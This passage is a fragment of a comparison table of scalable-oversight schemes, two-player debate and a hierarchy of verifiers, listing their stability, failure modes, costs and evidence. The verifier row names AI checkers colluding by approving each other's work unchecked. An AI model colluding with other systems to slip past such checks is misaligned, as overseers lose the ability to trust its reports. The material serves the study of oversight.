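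| Two-player debate | Always exists for debates of limited length, but may be mixed and need not favour the truth | Nobody can locate the flaw in a long argument, or the judge believes the wrong side | A debate for every question, in training or in use | Strongest of the four: training experiments and human trials, with mixed results |
| Verifier hierarchy | Depends on how the checkers are paid; careful checking and mutual approval can both be stable | All the checkers miss the same errors or approve each other's work without checking | A known fee for every level and every report | Moderate for shared errors and collusion, weak for complete chains |
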